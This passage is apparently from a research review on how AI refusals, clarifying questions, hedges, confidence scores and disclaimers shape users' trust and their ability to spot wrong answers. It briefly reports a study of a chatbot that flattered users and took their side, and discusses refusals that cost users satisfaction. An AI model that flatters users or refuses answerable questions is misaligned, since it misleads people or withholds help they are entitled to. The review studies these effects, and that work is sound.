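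People rated the AI's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, although occasional refusals could have suggested that it answered only when it was sure. Their ratings were correct in this experiment, because Nahar and colleagues had chosen the refused questions without regard to whether the AI would have got them right. Coverage therefore fell to 89% or 78%, while selective accuracy stayed at 50%. Refusals also did not change the gap between people's accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers. This is a rare test of whether refusals affect how well people tell right from wrong among the remaining answers, though it measured people's opinions rather than their decisions.

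Papenmeier and colleagues also found that people rated an abstaining system as about as competent and trustworthy as one that always made suggestions. But they gave equally high ratings to the system whose suggestions on ambiguous phrases were all wrong. Participants apparently could not tell how well the systems performed, so the result is weak evidence of how they would judge abstention after longer use.

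Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. A model can refuse a request in one conversation and grant a nearly identical one in another, partly by chance, so Kireyev compared such conversations. The study analysed 15 models in two public collections of real chats and obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

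Without this matching, refusals can appear to drive away many more users. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to three points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

These figures may not apply when a system says "I don't know", because Kireyev studied risky requests, which models mostly refuse as a matter of policy. Many of the models also date from 2023 or 2024. Users who end a conversation haven't necessarily given up on the service. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange, but we can't tell from that figure how many customers had the same failure and stayed.

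Refusals lower satisfaction and sometimes end a conversation, but there is no direct evidence for the mass departure that Xing predicts. To test that prediction, a company would have to follow users for weeks while its system honestly declined to answer some questions, and let them experience the consequences of wrong answers too. Developers can also change the abstention rate from 30% by choosing how sure a model must be before it answers, and they can require more certainty for drug doses than for film trivia.

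### Asking a question first

When a request leaves out something important, a system can ask about it instead of guessing or refusing. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such clarifying questions affect what people do with the answer that follows. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, with a list of firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their replies. Each participant received three plans, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one.

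People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt it understood them better. They spent less time reviewing its plans (an average of 55 seconds against 81) and reported less need to double-check them. Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

| | Correct plans accepted unchanged | Flawed plans accepted unchanged | d′ (calculated) |
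|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 0.66 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect plans, but barely changed how well they could tell them apart. If people had only lowered their threshold for accepting a plan, they would have accepted about 73% of the correct ones, close to the actual 76%.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it picked among the options at random, so people had good reason to ask for changes even when a plan met every requirement. They made requests based on personal preference in 19% of cases, compared with 11% when the assistant had asked first.

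But people were also more likely to miss errors on topics the assistant had asked about. In one task, the assistant asked whether participants wanted to install a smart lock themselves or have someone else do it. It followed their choice but proposed a lock that would arrive in two weeks, when the task required installation within one. Among people who had answered questions, 72% accepted the faulty part of a plan when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 59% when it concerned another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic can feel settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed the reply. People may instead have found the plan appealing because it matched their own choice, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

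## What happens when doubt is shown on the wrong answers?

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random. A 2026 experiment compared hedges that appeared only on wrong answers with hedges based on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

### Hedges on errors only

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of people solving a puzzle with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The person could see a target pattern of four blocks and described the pieces it needed. The AI could see 24 pieces, many of them similar, but not the target. It chose a piece, placed it and reported back. The person couldn't see which piece the AI had placed, so if two pieces fitted the description "pink spiral", a mistake could go unnoticed.

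In the experiment, 210 adults in the United Kingdom read these conversations up to one of the AI's replies and put themselves in the person's position. They estimated how likely the AI was to have placed the right piece and rated how confident it sounded. Then they chose whether to proceed, have the move undone, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same AI moves, only 36% of which were right. The first version had the AI's original messages. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third kept that description and added hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The fourth also kept the description, but added hedges wherever the model's uncertainty was high. The fifth had the original messages and a view of the board.

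| | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges on errors only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, hedges from the model's estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description without a hedge made a large, statistically significant difference, presumably because people could compare it with the instruction.

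Putting hedges on the wrong moves helped further. People accepted 59% of the wrong moves without a hedge but only 34% of the same moves with one, a significant drop. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. If the hedges had just made people warier of every move, acceptance of right moves would have fallen to about 60%. People who saw these hedges did about as well as those who could see the board.

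There is slightly weaker evidence that the hedges helped people tell right moves from wrong ones, and didn't just make them accept fewer wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong moves was 15.9 percentage points wider with the hedges than with the description alone. This difference was significant when Poelitz and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons on this measure, but not when they corrected for all their outcomes together.

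People still accepted a third of the hedged moves, even though every hedged move was wrong. They didn't know that a hedge always meant a wrong move, because the researchers explained the altered messages only afterwards. They also rated the interaction as less smooth with the hedges (3.3 out of 5) than with the original messages (4.1), which had left them unable to spot errors.

Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game. In a live game, a person could have given a clearer instruction and seen whether it helped. A real system also couldn't target its hedges at wrong moves this way, because if it could identify those moves, it could choose another piece instead.

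### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

For the more realistic version, the researchers separately prompted the model to assign probabilities to the 24 pieces. They added a hedge when these probabilities showed more uncertainty than an even split among about four pieces. This cut-off made hedges about as common as errors in the full set of recordings.

The hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were on errors. But 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have been on errors almost as often. The model's stated belief in its chosen piece separated right moves from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65 across all the recordings, but did no better than chance on the moves in this experiment.

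| | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right moves with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong moves without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right moves without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

The hedges seem to have reduced acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. But the fall from 57% to 41% was not significant, and the fall from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 moves, so Poelitz and colleagues treat it as descriptive. Acceptance across all right moves fell by 18 points, which was also not significant.

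People were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the model's hedges than with hedges only on errors. So the experiment shows that the placement of hedges matters, but not that badly placed hedges are worse than none.

Further tests suggest why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, its uncertainty rose along with its errors. When they added pieces that looked like the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty barely changed. The model's confidence often shifted to one of the look-alikes and was almost as high as it had been for the right piece, so a hedge triggered by uncertainty will tend to miss such mistakes.

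Newer models did only somewhat better. With GPT-5.5, adding a hedge whenever uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% of right ones.

### Do unmarked answers seem truer?

Acceptance of wrong answers that the model didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%. The rise is small and could be noise, but it resembles a known side effect of warnings. If a website marks some false stories as false, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect and tested it on news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

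In their first experiment, 5,271 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. Participants who saw no labels gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those in the group with labels gave the labelled false headlines 0.187 and the unlabelled ones 0.229. They also rated true headlines slightly higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. The increase for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the decrease for labelled ones.

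The second experiment used a more prominent warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline on social media. When no headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

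The stamps still helped overall. These figures imply that people would have shared about 21% of all the false headlines. But if stamps had covered less than about a third of the false headlines and people had reacted the same way, people would have shared more false headlines than with no stamps at all. The real threshold is probably lower, though, because readers who know that fact-checkers have reached only a few headlines should infer less from a missing stamp.

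People who saw stamps were reasonable to believe the unstamped headlines more, because 16 of those 20 headlines were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the group without stamps. But they also believed the four false unstamped headlines more.

Pennycook and colleagues also showed how to remove the effect. A third group saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines and "FALSE" stamps on three-quarters of the false ones. Unstamped headlines had therefore not been checked, and were equally likely to be true or false. This group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps.

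The same reasoning applies to AI answers, but when hedges are poorly targeted, a missing hedge justifies only a small increase in belief. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and hedges right and wrong answers at the rates found in *Wrong with Confidence*. An answer without a hedge then has a 73% chance of being right, so a reader who assumes it is safe will be much too confident.

Experiments with AI answers don't consistently show the implied truth effect, in which hedging some errors makes people more likely to accept the unhedged ones. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged some errors but no correct answers, acceptance of the unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. Acceptance of unhedged errors didn't rise in Kim and colleagues' experiment either, and in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals didn't make the remaining answers seem more accurate.

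One reason may be that a fact-checker's warning comes from someone other than the story's publisher, while a hedge comes from the same system that wrote the unhedged answers and so can make people doubt those too. Belief in the unhedged answers may also have less room to rise, since people often already treat a plain answer as nearly certain.

The nearest support comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which tested labels that identify images as AI-generated. The labels made people more susceptible to misleading images that were not AI-generated and so had no label. One possible explanation, according to the study, is that people misread the label as a verdict on truth and took its absence as a sign that the content was true, which is known as an implied truth effect. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.

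A chatbot could apply Pennycook and colleagues' remedy by marking which answers it has checked against a source and which it has not. Adding "I'm sure" to the unhedged answers would not serve the same purpose unless the chatbot's confidence were reliable.

### Scores that are too high or too low

A system can also overstate or understate its confidence in general. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects users and whether telling them about it helps.

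Participants said whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a percentage, and could then change their own. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average. Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, who did ten practice photos and then 30 more.

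In the first experiment, participants got no feedback and no information about whether the scores were accurate. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized it as such. Most thought the scores were about right. The groups behaved differently, although their trust in the AI did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, participants read before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and how accurate the AI had been overall. About three-quarters then identified the miscalibration correctly.

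| Average stated confidence | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 17% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, not told | 27% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, not told | 27% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, told | 20% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told | 27% | 29% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, told | 20% | 32% | 8.0 points |

The switching rates appear to be shares of all the photos the AI got right, or all those it got wrong, including photos where the participant already agreed with it. So the 27% doesn't mean that people turned down most of the right advice they needed.

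Overstated confidence led people to follow more of the AI's wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to follow less of its correct advice. In both cases, they gained significantly less from the AI than people who used a well-calibrated AI that was equally accurate.

Telling people that the AI was overconfident made them switch to wrong advice less often (32% of the time instead of 41%), but also to right advice less often (20% instead of 27%). Both changes were significant, and their effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Telling people that the AI was underconfident did not significantly change any of the behavioural measures.

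The explanation could have helped much more if it had included the size of the error. A user who knew that every score was ten points too high could have subtracted ten and been as well off as someone with a calibrated AI. But its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too far.

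That can't be the whole explanation, because the example for the underconfident AI exaggerated the gap in the same way. If people had overcorrected there too, they would have followed the AI much more often, and they did not. Li and colleagues found that both warnings lowered trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its scores, although the predictions were as accurate as before. For the overconfident AI, trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. People seem to have taken the AI's poor judgment of its own accuracy as a sign that its predictions were poor too.

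Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each one, because participants were not randomly assigned between them. The second experiment also introduced the statement and the feedback at the same time. But people with the well-calibrated AI got feedback too, and they behaved almost exactly like their counterparts in the first experiment. This suggests that learning about the miscalibration, more than feedback in general, caused the loss of trust.

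A general warning may not change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them and take their side. Banners that disclosed this tendency made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

### When calibrated scores clash with the user's own judgment

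Even perfectly calibrated scores may not lead people to the best decisions. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for yes/no decisions where the person also has an opinion. They assume that higher confidence in "yes", whether the person's own or the AI's, never makes a rational person less inclined to say yes. For some sets of cases, nobody who follows that rule can make the best decisions.

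The table below adds invented numbers to a small example from their proof. A doctor and an AI each judge whether patients have a disease. There are six equally common kinds of patient, and each filled cell gives the share who are ill.

| | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is low | 20% | – | – |
| Doctor's confidence is medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| Doctor's confidence is high | 80% | 20% | 80% |

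The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the patients it gives a 40% chance of being ill, 40% are ill (the average of 20%, 20% and 80%). The doctor's judgment is also sensible, since the share of patients who are ill rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as the doctor's confidence grows.

The best policy is to diagnose the disease in the cells marked 80% and rule it out in the others, which is right for 80% of patients. But when the AI shows 50%, this means diagnosing the disease if the doctor's confidence is medium and ruling it out if it is high. A doctor who won't reason backwards like this can be right for at most 70% of patients, which is still better than the 60% that either the doctor or the AI would get right alone.

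The AI's 50% is accurate on average, but it covers two groups with very different chances of a "yes" outcome, and the doctor is more confident of a "yes" in the group where it is less likely. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence "human-aligned" if the chance of a "yes" outcome never falls when the person's confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that with such scores, a person can follow the natural rule and still make the best possible decisions.

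One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would show 20% instead of 50% when the doctor's confidence was high, and 80% when it was medium. The system has to ask for the person's confidence before showing its own.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also reanalyse data from 471 people who had AI help with four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. The AI's confidence scores came closest to being human-aligned on the city task, the only one where people with AI help outperformed the AI alone. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers ask readers to treat the result with caution.

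For *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for an experiment using a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could revise their guess.

In the first three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated. For each AI estimate, half of the piles had more red cards than the estimate implied and half had fewer. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, they showed fewer red cards from the piles with more red than the AI estimated, and more red cards from the piles with less. So among piles with the same AI estimate, participants tended to be most confident of red when red was least likely.

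When people first guessed the worse colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. The theorem doesn't explain this large difference because, by the researchers' calculation, the best results available to a person who followed the natural rule hardly differed between the groups. The groups had also seen different selections of cards, which may have affected how willing they were to change their minds.

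A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its members saw the same kind of misleading cards as the least aligned group, but with recalibrated AI estimates. The researchers had recalibrated these for four levels of the participant's confidence, using data from 302 other players. This cut the worst violation of alignment from 20 percentage points to 12. Participants ended on the better colour only about two percentage points more often, whether or not they had started with it, and the evidence for that gain was strong only for rounds where the first guess was already the better one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a more thorough recalibration to help more.

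Alignment could also make an AI's scores easier to learn from. Someone with four levels of confidence who works with an AI that uses 100 different scores faces 400 combinations, and without alignment each might call for a different decision. With alignment, they need only four cut-offs on the AI's score, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment, the limit on how much a good learner loses through early mistakes does not depend on the number of AI scores. On data from two earlier experiments, a learner that relied on cut-offs could do better even when alignment was imperfect, but that learner was an algorithm, not a person.

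## Does admitting doubt make a speaker more trusted?

When a chatbot says "I'm not sure", it affects what users think of both the chatbot and its answer. Admitting doubt can make a speaker seem honest or poorly informed. Most research on which impression listeners form has studied human speakers, such as witnesses and financial advisors.

Admitting doubt can make people trust a speaker more while making them less sure of what the speaker says. A doctor who says "It's probably a virus, but I can't rule out bacteria" may seem more trustworthy than one who says "It's a virus", and still leave the patient less sure that it is a virus. The hedge is meant to have that effect, and it would have failed if it had left the patient more convinced of the virus than the plain statement did.

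### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release that appears to describe the same research, adds that the advisors judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, and that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor.

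People assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often, which Price and Stone call the confidence heuristic. This assumption is often sensible, since confidence and accuracy tend to go together, though sometimes only weakly.

Exaggerated probabilities are also hard to detect. If an advisor gives a stock a 90% chance of rising and it falls, that could just be bad luck. To see that 90% was too high, the students would have had to compare the advisor's probabilities with outcomes across many stocks.

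### When a confident witness is wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that getting a plain fact wrong damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been sure of it.

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness made an error, saying that the thief had left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

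The difference also seemed to affect the students' beliefs about the case. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an unsure prosecution witness made the error as when a confident one made none. But only about 12 students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in verdicts.

In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure one more credible.

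A 2008 follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that which of two witnesses people believed depended on whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone. The researchers suggest that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence about how well the two match for a given speaker.

People also need enough attention to use evidence about whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes a study in which two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, and the other only when right. Both then gave further testimony with full confidence. Adults mostly believed the witness who had been unsure when wrong, but adults who had to do a demanding mental task at the same time believed the one who had always been confident, as did children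 aged five and six.

### What people know about the outcome

The stock-market and courtroom findings seem to conflict because they come from different situations. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reproduced both findings by changing what people learned about an advisor's accuracy.

In one study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photos of their heads and shoulders. For each of the first five photos, participants made an estimate, received advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs", and could revise their estimate before learning the true weight. Each fictional advisor was either right on all five photos or wrong on all five, and had an average stated confidence of either 95% or 30%, which made four types of advisor.

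A second experiment with 377 people used only five photos and varied the feedback. One group learned after each photo how close the advice had been. The table shows how participants in both experiments rated their advisor's credibility, on a five-point scale, when they received this feedback for free.

| | Sure and right | Unsure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
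| First experiment | 4.00 | 3.67 | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Second experiment | 4.41 | 4.27 | 2.39 | 2.98 |

Admitting doubt made advisors seem more credible only when their advice was wrong. Even then, they scored well below advisors who were unsure but right. Advisors who were right scored slightly higher when they sounded sure, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

As a rough calculation, suppose that an advisor who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong gets the average of these ratings, weighted by how often they are right. An advisor who always sounds sure would then be rated higher than one who always sounds unsure if they are right more than 65% of the time using the first experiment's figures, or more than 81% using the second's. An advisor who sounds sure only when right would be rated higher than either, however often they are right. These thresholds are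 only an illustration, because no advisor in the experiments had a mixed record.

Expressing doubt also helped only an advisor's reputation. Sah and colleagues measured influence by weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the advisor's estimate in full. In the first experiment, this averaged 0.84 for advisors who had been right and 0.54 for those who had been wrong, and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference. When advisors had been wrong, people thought better of those who had been unsure, but did not follow their advice detectably more.

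Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisors as somewhat more credible than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20) and gave their advice much more weight (0.93 against 0.60). This is partly reasonable, because someone who claims to be 95% sure should influence you more than someone who claims to be 30% sure, if you take both at their word, but these advisors' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

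A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photo, when a perfect estimate earned two. Of the people with an unsure advisor, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure one. People in this group also followed sure advisors more (0.77 against 0.54), so the advisors they checked less were the ones whose errors would do more harm. The gap in how much people followed the two kinds of advisor was wider among those who never bought feedback (0.83 against 0.42) and disappeared among those who did, though the people who chose to check may have differed from the rest in other ways.

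Ulmer and colleagues argue that language models should express uncertainty more as people do, and they cite the witness studies as evidence that hedged statements earn "more resilient trust". That description is fair if "resilient" means that the trust survives an error, but it does not mean that hedging earns more trust to begin with.

Confident speakers don't always lose much standing when people learn they were wrong. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who said they were confident with people who showed it through their manner, such as posture or tone of voice. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. Once participants learned how badly the confident people had performed, they thought less of those who had stated their confidence than of the cautious people. But they still preferred those who had only acted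 confident to the cautious people, unless the behaviour was clearly tied to a claim that had proved false.

The researchers' explanation is plausible deniability. If someone says "I'm 95% sure", others can hold them to it, but nobody can say exactly how much confidence a loud voice expressed. Fluent prose might protect a chatbot in a similar way, since it conveys confidence without stating a level. But the experiments tested only people, and a chatbot's plain factual answer is easier to prove wrong than a person's confident posture.

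### Can an expert gain from doubt?

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) argued that doubt can make a speaker more persuasive when it is surprising. People expect experts to be sure of themselves, so an expert who expresses doubt may attract more interest. In three experiments, they found that experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty.

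This finding has not held up well, though it would suggest that hedging makes a chatbot's claims more convincing if users see chatbots as experts. In a replication of one of the experiments, 1,018 people read a restaurant recommendation. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations, which is a small effect. For non-experts the effect was 0.10 and could have been due to chance. People reading a recommendation do not yet know how it will turn out, like Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, and confidence did better in both cases.

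The evidence that doubt increases trust is stronger for moderate doubt than for outright uncertainty. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that an expert witness was most credible when moderately confident. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more from one prediction to the next.

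That last result fits the idea that people value doubt when it seems selective. An advisor who is 90% sure of one prediction and 55% sure of another seems able to tell easy cases from hard ones. But varied confidence doesn't prove this ability, because an advisor could vary it at random and a listener who doesn't know the outcomes couldn't tell.

Expressing doubt in a forecast can also lower trust in the forecast itself. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) compared precise and vague forecasts in text, speech and charts. In text, people trusted the most concrete version most and the vaguest least. Trust did not fall steadily as the number of hedges rose, but putting the hedges in italics reduced it. Precision made no significant difference to trust in speech or charts. The ratings measured trust in the forecast, so people could have trusted it less while still thinking its author honest.

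### Medium uncertainty in a word game

The best-known evidence that an AI system can benefit from expressing moderate doubt comes from an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee. In it, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players guess words from short clues, with a language model as their assistant. The researchers varied the assistant's accuracy and how much uncertainty it expressed in its wording. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, greater satisfaction and better performance in the game than either high or low uncertainty, whatever the assistant's accuracy.

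The most uncertain assistant did worse than the moderately uncertain one, so this is not evidence that more humility earns more trust. It is also unclear whether moderate uncertainty would do better than no expression of confidence. Xu and colleagues give "I'm sure that" as a typical expression from a language model. If their low-uncertainty assistant talked like that, it may have done worse because it sounded overconfident. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters slightly preferred plain statements to emphatically confident ones.

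Designers should be cautious about a tone that raises trust whatever the assistant's accuracy, because it does not help users tell an assistant that is often wrong from one that is usually right. Xu and colleagues did find in participants' comments that people noticed differences in uncertainty at different levels of accuracy, which the ratings had not fully captured. They advise developers to balance expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

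Better performance is the more interesting result, because trust and satisfaction could rise without helping anyone. Moderate wording may have led players to weigh the assistant's suggestions against their own ideas, instead of following or ignoring them. This is easier in Codenames, where players have their own hunches about which words a clue refers to, than for people asking about an unfamiliar drug or law, who usually have none. The groups were also small. Each of the three levels of uncertainty would have had about 50 people, with fewer still at each level of accuracy.

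### The same words in a different setting

How much people rely on a hedged answer also depends on the context of the hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *REL-A.I.* with a trivia game similar to the one in their earlier study, which used an invented agent called Marvin. Players saw the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I believe it's", but not the answer. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants and used phrases that nine real models had often produced.

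In one experiment, players met two agents that used the same expressions of confidence, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised players' ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%. Reliance rose by only 1.7% on average, although this was statistically significant.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, stating that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. That figure comes from grouping players by how competent they thought the friendly agent was and comparing reliance between the groups, so it does not measure the effect of the greetings. Players who were already inclined to rely on the agent may have rated it as more competent, which means the comparison cannot show that looking competent caused players to rely on it more.

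Yazan and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued against experts over a flood-defence budget. A warm version, which praised the user's questions and used emojis, was less persuasive than a neutral one unless it also tailored its explanations to the user's job or hobbies. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on how many people followed the chatbot's advice.

How much players relied on a statement also depended on what else the agent said. In another of the *REL-A.I.* experiments, two agents each made 20 moderately confident statements, such as "I believe it's". One agent also made ten highly confident statements, and the other made ten hedged ones. Players relied significantly more on the moderate statements from the agent that also hedged, probably because "I believe it's" sounds more confident alongside "It could be" than alongside "I'm certain it's".

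So hedging some answers can make others more convincing, even when the wording of those others stays the same. This is closer to a contrast effect than to a reward for humility. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers when other answers were hedged. Those participants read full answers and could look things up, while the players in the trivia game could judge only by the wording.

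Players also relied on the agent about 10% more for questions that involved calculation than for other questions when it expressed the same level of confidence. They may have assumed that computers are good at arithmetic. A phrase that makes people cautious enough in one subject may therefore not make them cautious enough in another.

### Do people read a disclaimer as honesty?

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a warning can raise trust in AI. According to this exploratory study, some people took disclaimers as signs that a system was honest and aware of its limits, and so trusted it more.

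The study used 24 short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Its 52 participants each saw some of the texts and together gave 378 sets of ratings. Some texts had no disclaimer. Others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted the text, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. After rating the texts, they answered open questions about AI, responsibility and trust.

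The claim about honesty is based on these open answers. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar does not say how many others felt the same way, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

The ratings do not show that disclaimers increased trust. Todkar compares average trust across topics and between texts with and without persuasive phrases, but not between texts with and without a disclaimer. Texts about AI averaged 3.84 out of 5, about the same as finance (3.85) and lower than medicine (4.15). Todkar notes that trust in the AI texts was above the midpoint of the scale despite the warnings. This shows only that the warnings did not destroy trust, since the same texts might have scored higher or lower without them.

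Participants' ratings of the disclaimer's influence are also weak evidence of its actual effect, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5. The version rated most influential, in bold at the end, scored 3.40.

The disclaimer's wording is another problem with treating the result as evidence about AI humility. The disclaimer on the AI texts read "This is general information about AI systems and may be inaccurate or incomplete." Readers could easily have taken this as a publisher's standard notice about an article, not as an AI system admitting its own doubt.

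Admitting doubt could still plausibly make a speaker more trusted. Some of the chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed also saw low-confidence labels as a form of transparency. But their comments don't show that this reaction is common, or that it outweighs the caution the labels produce in everyone else.

### Is there a humility bonus for AI?

*Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers with an AI decision aid, comes closest to showing in a real setting that people trust an AI system more simply because it admits doubt. Before using the tool, drivers who saw its estimates as ranges trusted it more than those who didn't (4.18 against 3.34, a significant difference). During use, the gap narrowed to 3.52 against 3.16 and was no longer significant. After use, it was gone (3.52 against 3.59).

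Even the early advantage may have had little to do with humility. The researchers suspect that drivers trusted the ranges because they suited the task and didn't require anyone to interpret probabilities. A range can be more useful than a single number whether or not it makes the tool seem humble. The later figures are also hard to interpret because some drivers dropped out, and those who had lost trust may have been the most likely to leave.

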